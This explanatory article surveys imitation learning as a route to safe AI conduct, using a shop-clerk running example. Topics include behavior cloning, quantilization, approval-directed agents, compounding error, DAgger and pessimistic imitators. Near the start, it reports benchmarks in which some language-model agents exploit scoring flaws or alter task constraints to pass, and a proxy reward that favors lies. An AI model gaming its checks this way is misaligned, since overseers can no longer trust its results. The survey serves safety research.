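# Imitating human behavior as a way to get good conduct from AI without aligned goals

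## What would it mean for an AI to behave well without good goals?

Imitation-based approaches to AI safety try to get good conduct from an AI by tying its actions to human ones, instead of giving it a goal and trusting the goal to be right. The simplest is to train a system to copy what a decent person does. Another has the system take whichever action a human supervisor would rate most highly, and a third has it pick at random among the better things a person might plausibly do. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, proposed all of these in the 2010s, largely as thought experiments about machines that did not yet exist. The subject is more practical now, because the language models behind chatbots and software agents are first trained to imitate human text and then trained further to get results.

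### Conduct and aims

Someone who watched a clerk at an online shop answer customer emails for long enough could write down a rule for the clerk's behavior. For example, when a customer reports a cracked kettle, the clerk sends a refund 70% of the time, offers a replacement 25% of the time, and otherwise asks for a photograph. A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is called a policy. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in situation s.

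A policy leaves out motives. Suppose one clerk likes helping people, and another will be polite only until he gets a promised reference. As long as both send the same replies to the same emails, they have the same policy, and customers do equally well with either.

Much of the worry about advanced AI is about its goals. A system that plans toward a goal looks for whatever means will work, so a very capable planner with a slightly wrong goal can use means that nobody foresaw. But goals cause harm only through actions. If a system acted decently in every situation it met, its goals, or lack of them, would not affect anyone's safety.

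The difficulty is with "every situation", because the second clerk may start ignoring emails once the reference is signed, and reading the earlier replies would not have revealed this. Knowing someone's goals is useful because it helps predict what they will do in circumstances no one has observed yet. Anyone who proposes to do without good goals needs another reason to expect decent behavior in those circumstances.

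### Why goals are hard to get right

The usual way to make a machine pursue something is reinforcement learning, which is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher score, called the reward. A shop training a machine clerk this way would want to reward replies that are honest, kind and useful and do not give the shop's money away, but nobody can compute a score for that. The shop could instead use the star ratings that customers leave afterward. These ratings would be a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want but does not match it exactly.

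*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the mismatch precisely. In its notation, r*(x, y) is how good output y really is as a response to input x, and r̃(x, y) is the measured score. Misspecification occurs whenever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r*. For example, if a customer wants a refund on a toaster whose warranty has run out, a truthful refusal might earn two stars and a false promise that the money is on its way might earn five, so r̃ ranks the lie above the truth while r* does the reverse. Early in training this hardly matters, because replies that please customers are mostly better replies. Further training pushes the system toward outputs unlike those for which the score made sense, where the score depends more on the surface features of quality than on quality itself.

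Careful drafting has not solved this. Taylor et al. (2016) considered the instruction to find a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic, and observed that naive attempts to formalize such objectives usually turn out to reward something unintended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language-model agents with access to software tools exploit flaws in the way a task is scored. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to alter a task's constraints to pass it. The 0% rates show that capable systems can get through a given set of tests without cheating, but they don't explain why those two models didn't cheat.

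In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models that had not been trained on the tasks scored well on the reward they could observe but poorly on safety objectives hidden from them. Some of the behavior that looked safe came from the models misunderstanding the task.

Training an AI on a flawless score might still fail to instill the goal behind it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that are always right. Training doesn't determine whether the agent learns to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, because both policies do equally well on the training examples. They give different answers on adversarial code, where the engineer's label differs from the correct one. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system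 remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

### Copying the clerk

The shop does, however, have several years of sent mail. Most people can recognize a decent reply, and many can write one, without being able to define decency. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the main motivation for imitation learning is that in many domains it is simple to demonstrate the behavior one wants but hard to design a reward that would produce it.

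An imitator is an AI trained to copy a person, called the demonstrator, by taking each action with the same probability as that person would in the same situation. The simplest way to build one is behavior cloning, in which the AI learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from recorded examples, with no further contact with the demonstrator.

For the shop it goes like this. Someone exports the archive as pairs, each holding an email and what the clerk did about it. Among them are 100 emails about cracked kettles, to which the clerk responded with 70 refunds, 25 replacements and 5 requests for a photograph. A neural network reads each email and puts a probability on each possible response. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty

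L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the i-th email, aᵢ is what the clerk actually did, and n is the number of pairs. The penalty is large when the network gave a low probability to the thing the clerk did. A network that spreads its bets evenly over the three responses pays about 1.10 per kettle email. One that puts 98% on a refund and 1% on each alternative pays about 1.40, because the 30 other cases cost it dearly. The lowest possible penalty, about 0.75, goes to the network that answers 70%, 25% and 5%, which are the clerk's own frequencies. In use, the machine draws a response at random with those probabilities.

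The formula has no term for customer satisfaction or any other consequence of a reply. It also doesn't measure how good the clerk is. Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator in their analysis can have any policy, including a suboptimal one, so if the clerk is curt on Mondays, the successor will be too.

The archive is also less informative than the example suggests. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) points out that an imitation learner normally sees only the action the demonstrator chose, not how probable the alternatives were. If the clerk gave a refund but nearly asked for a photograph, the archive shows only the refund. The network can estimate how often each action is chosen only from many similar emails, and since no two emails are quite alike, it has to learn which ones count as similar.

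### Predicting the next word

A real reply is a string of words and not a choice from a menu of three, but the method carries over with almost no change. Let the situation be the customer's email plus whatever the clerk has typed so far, and let the action be the next word. The probability of a whole reply is then the product of the probabilities of its words:

π(reply | email) = π(w₁ | email) × π(w₂ | email, w₁) × π(w₃ | email, w₁, w₂) × …

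The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditioned on the prompt and the words before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a network that learns to predict each next word also learns to imitate whole replies.

Developers train language models in this way on far more data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. A base language model has been trained only to predict text, not yet to be helpful or get results. Supervised fine-tuning is a later stage that trains the model on chosen examples of good answers. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both stages as mainly imitation learning, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It also notes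 that generating text one token at a time runs into many of the classic problems of behavior cloning.

Training AI by imitation was already common before large language models. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that object-recognition systems copy human labelers, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He counted reinforcement learning as an exception, and noted that rewards were already hard to define outside simple domains. Reinforcement learning has become more important since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from further training of the base model and from extra computation at the time of use. Current systems are trained to imitate, with a good deal of reinforcement learning added afterward.

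A base model learns to imitate everyone whose writing is in its training data, scammers as well as decent people. The text it is given determines whose manner it continues in.

### Acting like the clerk and wanting what the clerk wants

A cleverer machine might infer from the archive what the clerk was trying to achieve. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish between how a demonstrator acts and why. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the why by looking for a reward function that would explain the recorded behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a machine to pursue that reward, sometimes better than the demonstrator did.

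Suppose an AI learns to answer a shop's customers from an archive of a clerk's emails. Inferring the clerk's purposes can help it handle changes. If the shop switches couriers, an AI that only copies the clerk may keep sending customers to the old tracking page, while one that understood the link's purpose would find the new page. But the AI may infer the wrong purpose. Refunds tend to end a correspondence, so the archive is also consistent with the clerk wanting customers to stop writing. A capable planner with that goal might find that blocking customers' addresses works better than refunding them. Training would still push an imitator with the same mistaken theory to send refunds, because the archive contains refunds and any other prediction raises its penalty.

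The two methods are harder to tell apart by a system's internal workings than from the outside. Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?* discusses the objection that the simplest way to represent a policy is often as a goal plus a model of the world. If so, a good predictor of the clerk may well contain some representation of what the clerk wants. An imitator would use that representation to guess the clerk's next reply, while a system based on goal inference would treat it as a target to pursue by any effective means. Whether training can reliably produce the first kind of system is one of the sharper disputes in this area.

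### Three proposals for the machine clerk

With the archive, the shop could tell its machine to do what the clerk would do, or what the clerk's manager would approve of. It could also have the machine consider replies the clerk might write and choose among the better ones.

Michael Cohen's short 2019 forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes an ambitious version of the first idea. A group of people in a house with a computer are shown images, videos and audio files, and they respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that happens between keystrokes is an observation. A learning algorithm finds the group's most probable policy given these records, and the designers then freeze it. Cohen suggested that the people could be happy ones who earnestly try to follow instructions. Many copies of the policy, running much faster than human thought, might then do enough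 useful work to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI of another kind. These copies differ from the customer service machine in the shop only in whom they imitate and how well.

The manager's version comes from Christiano's blog posts of the mid-2010s. *Approval directed agents* proposes an alternative to machines that pursue goals. The system estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The manager need not read every email, since the ratings are mostly predictions. The machine may send a reply that the clerk would never have thought of, as long as the manager would have liked it on reflection. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggested that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the person judging them, and that imitation suits strong ones,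 which can copy a person successfully. But Christiano acknowledged that practical systems tend to be very powerful in some respects and below human level in others, so a machine might be able to manipulate its overseer without being able to imitate one.

Jessica Taylor developed the remaining proposal, quantilization, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her first forum post on it dates from September 28, 2015, according to the topic page *Quantilization*, and a workshop paper followed. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, usually human ones, called the base distribution. It ranks those actions by a proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the shop, the machine could draft 100 replies like the clerk's, rank them by the star rating it expects each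 to earn, and send one of the top ten at random. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The machine favors replies it expects to rate well, but it would send the lie about the toaster refund at most about ten times as often as the clerk would. Taylor proved the general form of this limit.

All three approaches rely on human conduct, or on human judgment of single actions, to get good behavior that would otherwise require a correct goal. None of them eliminates goals entirely. A quantilizer still has a score, and an approval-directed agent still searches for the action with the highest rating.

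### What good conduct depends on

The most direct argument that copying humans should be safe comes from *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which also replies to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept its extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell from one. They reason that training a system to be indistinguishable from people pushes it toward a safe target, and that any argument that this ends in disaster has to make each of its steps plausible.

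The same reasoning works for smaller matters. If the clerk doesn't lie to customers, and the machine does what the clerk would do, then the machine doesn't lie to customers. This holds only if the person being imitated behaves well and the machine imitates them faithfully, including in situations the examples didn't cover.

The first condition is that the people being imitated behave well. An AI that imitates a clerk who fobs off elderly customers will do the same. One reply to *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the harder problem that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case an accurate copy of them would not be safe there either. The clerk has never had to make a terrible decision, so neither the clerk nor the shop's owner knows what the clerk would do.

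No imitation will be perfect, so the second condition depends on how much harm a small inaccuracy does. Cohen argued in the same discussion that a slight error about human values matters less in an imitator than in a reinforcement learner. A planner can push a small error in its goal to an extreme, while a copy with a small error acts slightly differently from the clerk. Modeling a person as wholly indifferent to human life would be a very large error. This argument is plausible for conduct as a whole, but weaker for tasks that require precision. Ahmed and Begum (2026) report in *TAIL-Safe* that robots that learn manipulation by imitation often fail even in situations like those they trained on, because small approximation errors and slight differences in the starting position are enough to spoil the attempt.

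The third condition is the only one the shop cannot check by reading its archive. Ahmed and Begum consider imitation-learned robot policies unsafe to deploy in the field, where unfamiliar situations are common, and they add a separate monitor that steers the robot back when success starts to look unlikely. Small mistakes can also create unfamiliar situations, since each may lead a little further from the examples. This is known as compounding error. Other situations are new because the clerk is now a machine. Customers will find out that it never tires of answering the same plea, and some will keep rewording theirs until one version gets the refund. No one tried that on the human clerk, so the archive does not record what the clerk would have done.

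## Why do copies drift away from the people they copy?

An imitator can go wrong in its very first reply, before any earlier mistake has put it in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the shop's order system has a box marked "refund issued", which the clerk ticks after deciding on a refund and before writing the email. A network trained with the box as part of its input will learn that a tick almost always comes before a refund email. It will predict old emails very accurately, including ones held back from training. But once the clerk leaves and nobody ticks the box, the network will stop giving refunds.

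### Learning the wrong cue

A copy can drift from the person it copies because it has learned a cue that merely accompanies the right action, a mistake researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, while the second has the dashboard hidden. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. Although both networks predict the recorded driver's actions well, only the second can drive.

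De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations and let one of each pair see the demonstrator's previous action. Those networks needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did, even though they had more information. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted unseen demonstrations better than the other network but scored fewer points when it played. Another team had already found the same pattern in a realistic driving simulation. Copies that saw the car's recent path predicted the driver better than copies that didn't, but they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

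A copy can learn to predict a person's next action from the previous one, because people mostly keep doing what they were just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion. A driving copy that only repeats its last action is right nearly all the time, but it fails to brake when a human driver would.

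More recordings of the same kind may not help, since the light and the braking go together in all of them. Someone has to intervene to separate the two. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then tried out different subsets in the task, or asked the demonstrator about situations where different subsets led to different actions. In the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs closed most of the gap. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the system's starting state instead, which did not require questioning the demonstrator. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the demonstrator. So far these remedies have worked in small simulated systems, where researchers can list the candidate cues, but nobody can do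 that for an archive of emails.

### When exact copying is impossible

The network with the dashboard could have learned to watch the road, but sometimes a machine can't do what the person does, and then it is unclear what a good copy would be. Christiano raised this problem in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. In his account, a copycat is attractive because it never does anything its user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. He considered the approach seriously flawed, though he thought some common objections could be met. For instance, if a human performs a task badly, the AI can imitate a human who has help from another AI.

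His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Suppose it fails in a fraction f of its trials and stacks slowly in the rest. Their behavior matches only when both fail, which has probability 0.05 × f. This probability is highest when f = 1, so the best copy by this measure fails every time.

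Other measures lead to the same result. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence from the person of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. A robot that sometimes stacks slowly has an infinite divergence because the person never does that, even though slow stacking is what everyone wants from the robot. Christiano concluded that designers have no guarantee that a copy will do only what they would do, and shouldn't want one. The copy's behavior depends on how the system approximates actions it can't reproduce exactly. His fallback was to have a person score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior, and to maximize that score. Maximizing has its own problems, so he was also interested in fixing direct imitation.

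A machine that imitates a clerk's emails can write the same words as the clerk and still say something false. Suppose the archive of the clerk's emails is full of replies like "I've just checked the stockroom and we have two left." A machine with no access to the stockroom can reproduce that sentence perfectly, though it has checked nothing. The honest reply, that it cannot check, appears nowhere in the archive, so a machine that gives it is a worse copy of the clerk's emails.

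### How closely can a model copy a particular person?

Language models let researchers measure directly how closely a copy matches the person it imitates. The most thorough attempt so far is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave the model information about one person at a time, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person.

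| What the prediction rests on | Matches with the person's answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both kinds of material, the model gets about two thirds of the way from always guessing the most common answer to matching people as consistently as they match themselves. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised the figure to 75.2%.

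The games measure conduct more directly than the survey does, since they test whether people share, trust and cooperate when it costs them money. The interviews did not help predict choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given a person's interview and survey answers missed that person's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the sample's average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people came closer than real people to the choices that maximize earnings. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model gave almost everyone the same answer and was now too generous. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is involved.

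Copies have been less accurate in other tests. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's responses and those of their simulated twins, which were barely more accurate than the same model with no personal information. When Park and colleagues supplied only demographic facts, the simulation matched a generic one 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. When they added the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Accuracy evidently depends a great deal on how much the model knows about someone and on the kind of behavior being copied.

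Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to imitate people in general, using more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. For people whose choices were not in its training data, the resulting model, Centaur, had an average penalty of 0.44 per choice, computed as in behavior cloning. That amounts to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. The equivalent probability was about 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning and about 57% for specialized psychological models.

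*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behavior without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data no human could have produced. This is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but for someone who only wants decent actions, it matters mainly in untested situations.

### Predicting a choice and living with it

These measurements mostly put the model in situations that a person created, but a deployed copy has to act in situations that result from its own earlier actions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict people's choices well and still act very differently from them. In one of its tasks, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. For 50 rounds the first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds swap without warning. People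 switch machines within several rounds. The rule "choose whatever you chose last time" predicts such a player quite well, missing little except the switch. But when the rule plays by itself, it tends to stay with the first machine even after the odds swap.

Centaur showed some of this weakness. On test data from a standard model of human learning, it predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when Namazova and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it, it adapted only weakly after the odds changed, and in some runs it never switched from the first machine. Llama adapted more convincingly. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration from their own simulations of that task. The two teams compared different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

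*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulated choices useful for discovering theories that also hold for people. In that experiment, no choice affected any later one, and participants received no feedback. The paper lists this independence among the likely reasons for the success.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a copy takes the wrong action in 0.1% of steps, and its task lasts 1,000 steps. The number of steps before the task ends is called the horizon, T. If the copy returns to a familiar situation right after each error, it will make 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 error on average, which would be a minor concern.

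Now suppose that it never recovers, so that the first error spoils its own step and every step after it. Step t is lost if at least one error has occurred by then, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.999^t. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of lost steps:

lost steps = Σ (1 − 0.999^t), for t from 1 to T, = T − 999 × (1 − 0.999^T).

This loss is about 5 for T = 100 and about 368 for T = 1,000, so making the task ten times longer makes the loss about 75 times larger. Around 37% of the long runs still contain no error, so someone who watched only one or two could easily miss the problem.

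This is an extreme case of compounding error. The machine clerk might wrongly tell a customer that a refund is on its way. A week later the customer writes to ask where the money is. The archive has few emails like this one because the human clerk rarely made false promises, so the machine's next reply is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. If the copy errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets, then

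J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The bound has one factor of T because the copy has T chances to make its first error, and another because that error can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 lost steps out of 100, twice the figure above. Over 1,000 steps, it allows all 1,000 to be lost. A better proof from the same assumptions would not remove the square, because in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T.

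### Asking the demonstrator about the copy's mistakes

The demonstrator's records cover only the situations the demonstrator got into. A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, fills in the ones that the copy gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as a loop:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a first copy trains on the record.
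2. The copy performs the task, mistakes included, and the designers log every situation it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The designers add the labeled situations to the old record and train a new copy on everything.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designers keep whichever copy does best in testing. In the shop, the clerk would read the conversations the machine had mishandled and write the reply each one now needed. The archive would then contain examples of what to do after promising a refund by mistake.

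With these labels, the designers can measure and reduce the error rate in the copy's own situations. If that rate is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. If the demonstrator can always recover within three steps, u is about 3, and a copy with an error rate of 0.1% loses about 3 steps in 1,000. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as emailing one customer's home address to another. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

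Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. It outperformed earlier methods on both, but it takes a lot of labor. To overcome the misleading cue in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, DAgger needed hundreds of answers from the demonstrator in the simpler control task and tens of thousands in the harder one. Some situations, such as the moments before a crash, are also too dangerous for a demonstrator. In a later proposal, the pessimistic imitator, the copy queries the demonstrator only where it is uncertain.

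### When the length of the task stops mattering

In 2024, Foster and colleagues revised the view, based on the quadratic bound, that plain behavior cloning is a poor choice for long tasks. The older argument takes the error rate per step as given and calculates how errors accumulate. But the error rate depends on training, and longer demonstrations contain more evidence. A policy that errs in 0.1% of steps makes at least one error in 63% of 1,000-step runs, so a handful of complete demonstrations would be enough to expose it.

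The simplest case is a clerk who always does the same thing in the same situation. The probability that a candidate policy departs from the clerk at least once in a run is the same whether the clerk or the candidate is acting, because both follow the same path until the first departure. The old argument became weaker when it moved from the clerk's situations to the copy's, and comparing whole runs avoids that step.

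We still need to show that training makes p small. If a deterministic candidate departs from the clerk in a run with probability p, its chance of matching all n demonstrations is (1 − p)^n. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, we can be 99% sure that every candidate that matches them all departs from the clerk in fewer than 0.2% of runs, regardless of how many steps a run has.

Foster and colleagues' theorem covers copies that act at random too. It applies to behavior cloning with its usual penalty, known as logarithmic loss. Minimizing this penalty amounts to choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable as wholes. For a predictable demonstrator, the copy's expected shortfall is at most

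8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the most reward a run can earn, N is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon appears nowhere in the formula.

The shortfall can grow with task length if the assumptions fail. R has to stay fixed as tasks get longer. If every step can earn up to one point, then R = T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to length, which is still better than growing with its square. N must not grow too quickly either. That is reasonable when one network chooses the action at every step, but a separate policy for each step would add another factor of T. Most importantly, the demonstrator's own policy has to be among the candidates.

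Real clerks are less predictable. The one in the shop refunds a broken kettle 70% of the time, and two clerks with exactly that policy would soon disagree, so counting disagreements no longer works. Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall in this case shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cut it by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. If the total reward is bounded, the shortfall still does not depend on the horizon. If the reward grows with each step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, and asking the demonstrator more questions, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this in general. When no single action changes the outcome by much, the number grows only linearly.

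DAgger can still do better than learning from recordings alone in particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A copy that learns only from recordings has to master the first step, while one trained with DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

The experiments fit the theory, though the conditions favored it. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, copies did no worse relative to the demonstrator as the horizon grew. The demonstrator in these tasks was a network and the copies shared its design, so an exact copy was possible. In a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, copies fell further short on longer sequences, apparently because the demonstrator's policy became more complicated.

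No language model contains an exact copy of everyone who has written on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with length again when the demonstrator's policy is not among the candidates. Even if some candidate is close to the demonstrator over whole sequences, training on next-token prediction may select a different one whose squared error is larger by a factor proportional to the length. Every training method that adds up a separate penalty for each token has this weakness. Another method avoids it but needs an impractical amount of computation, and the paper proves for one simple class of models, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can do much better. Christiano's point about the block-stacking robot therefore applies to text too. When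 an exact copy is out of reach, the training method determines which inexact copy results, and that copy may not be the closest one available.

### Steering wheels and robot arms

Words come from a fixed list, so a copy can choose exactly the word the clerk would have chosen. But a steering angle can take any value, and a copy that turns the wheel 12.31 degrees instead of 12.30 has taken a different action. By that standard, even an excellent copy is wrong at every step. The log-loss argument relies on exact agreement, so it doesn't carry over to a predictable demonstrator with continuous actions.

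Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, a copy's error can grow much faster than quadratically with the number of steps, T. They constructed tasks in which the copy's error in use exceeds its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. This happens even though the demonstrator acts smoothly and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away quickly.

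The copy lacks knowledge of the system it is controlling. Simchowitz and colleagues imagine two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections steady one system and would destabilize the other, and the recordings do not show which system the copy is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a bad imitation. Any smooth rule the copy learns from the recordings will amplify the copy's small errors in one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a task, a controller that did nothing had less error at the end than any of the learned ones.

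The result covers only copies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with any randomness the same in every state. Robotics researchers were already using more complicated copies, which may work partly because the result doesn't cover them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices prevent errors from growing exponentially. In action chunking, the copy carries out a short series of actions before it observes the state again. If the system is stable, small errors fade during the series instead of affecting the next decision.

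Drift is harder to prevent in an unstable system, such as a robot that falls over unless something keeps balancing it. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can keep the copy's errors from growing exponentially in all such systems. Adding random noise to the demonstrator's movements helps, because the recordings then show how the demonstrator recovers from small disturbances. In tests on a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods like DAgger, without anyone having to review the copy's mistakes. The shop could similarly insert an occasional wrong reply into practice conversations and record how the clerk corrects it.

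### Agents that read their own mistakes

A language-model agent on a long task works from a transcript that includes everything it has done so far. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how well models carry out long series of steps and found that errors in the transcript make further errors more likely. The paper's name for this is self-conditioning.

Imitation could explain why a model becomes careless after making mistakes. A model that learned to continue text will try to continue it in the manner of whoever wrote it, and a transcript full of mistakes looks like the work of someone careless. If so, this kind of drift has little to do with unfamiliar situations, since the model may have seen plenty of careless work in training and be copying it accurately. The explanation is hard to test on today's agents because they have also been trained to get results, which can change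 their conduct in other ways.

A made-up example shows why the effect matters for long tasks. Suppose an agent's error rate starts at 0.1% per step and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each error already in the transcript. The agent would make on average about 3 errors over 1,000 steps and 27 over 2,000, compared with 1 and 2 if the rate stayed constant. The arithmetic earlier in this section assumed a constant rate, so it is too optimistic for an agent like this.

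Telling the model to check its own work did not completely remove the effect. In tests on Google's Gemma 3 12B, taking a majority vote among several attempts barely helped. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, because it no longer saw its older errors. This approach suits tasks in which each step depends only on the last few. A clerk who remembered only the last few emails would make fewer mistakes out of habit, but would also forget earlier promises to customers.

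## Can an imitator ask for help where it is unsure?

Methods such as DAgger teach a copy to recover from its mistakes, but the copy has to make the mistakes first. This is harmless in practice conversations, which the shop can restart, but not when a real customer has already read a false promise. A safer machine would detect when it was unsure what the clerk would do and ask for help before replying.

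*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator for help. It can start with no knowledge of the demonstrator and learn while it acts.

### Why restarts matter

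Earlier guarantees for imitation assume that the task ends and restarts. Ross and Bagnell's bound, for example, covers runs of T steps, each starting afresh regardless of what happened in the one before. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driving system that gets a new car after every crash. Their example of work without restarts is emailing potential clients as a sales representative. Nobody can reset a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might want.

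*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, a learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't recover if it picks the wrong one. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that good performance later can make up for any error. Alternatively, the learner could ask someone who already knows which action is safe.

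### One step, worked by hand

The pessimistic imitator starts with a collection of models of the clerk. Each model is a complete policy, and each has a prior weight that reflects how likely it seemed at the outset. Whenever the clerk acts, the machine multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the clerk's action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ), over the steps k at which the clerk acted.

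Here h is the history so far, and w(π | h) is called the posterior weight. The machine's own replies don't affect the weights, because they contain no new evidence about the clerk.

Next, the machine ranks the models by posterior weight and decides which ones to take seriously. It keeps the n-th model if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a small number that the designers choose. A smaller α keeps more models in this plausible set, which makes the machine more cautious and means more questions for the clerk.

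Suppose α is 0.01 and only two models remain. Model A has weight 0.8 and model B has weight 0.2, so both are plausible. A customer writes about a cracked kettle.

| | Refund | Replacement | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Machine acting alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

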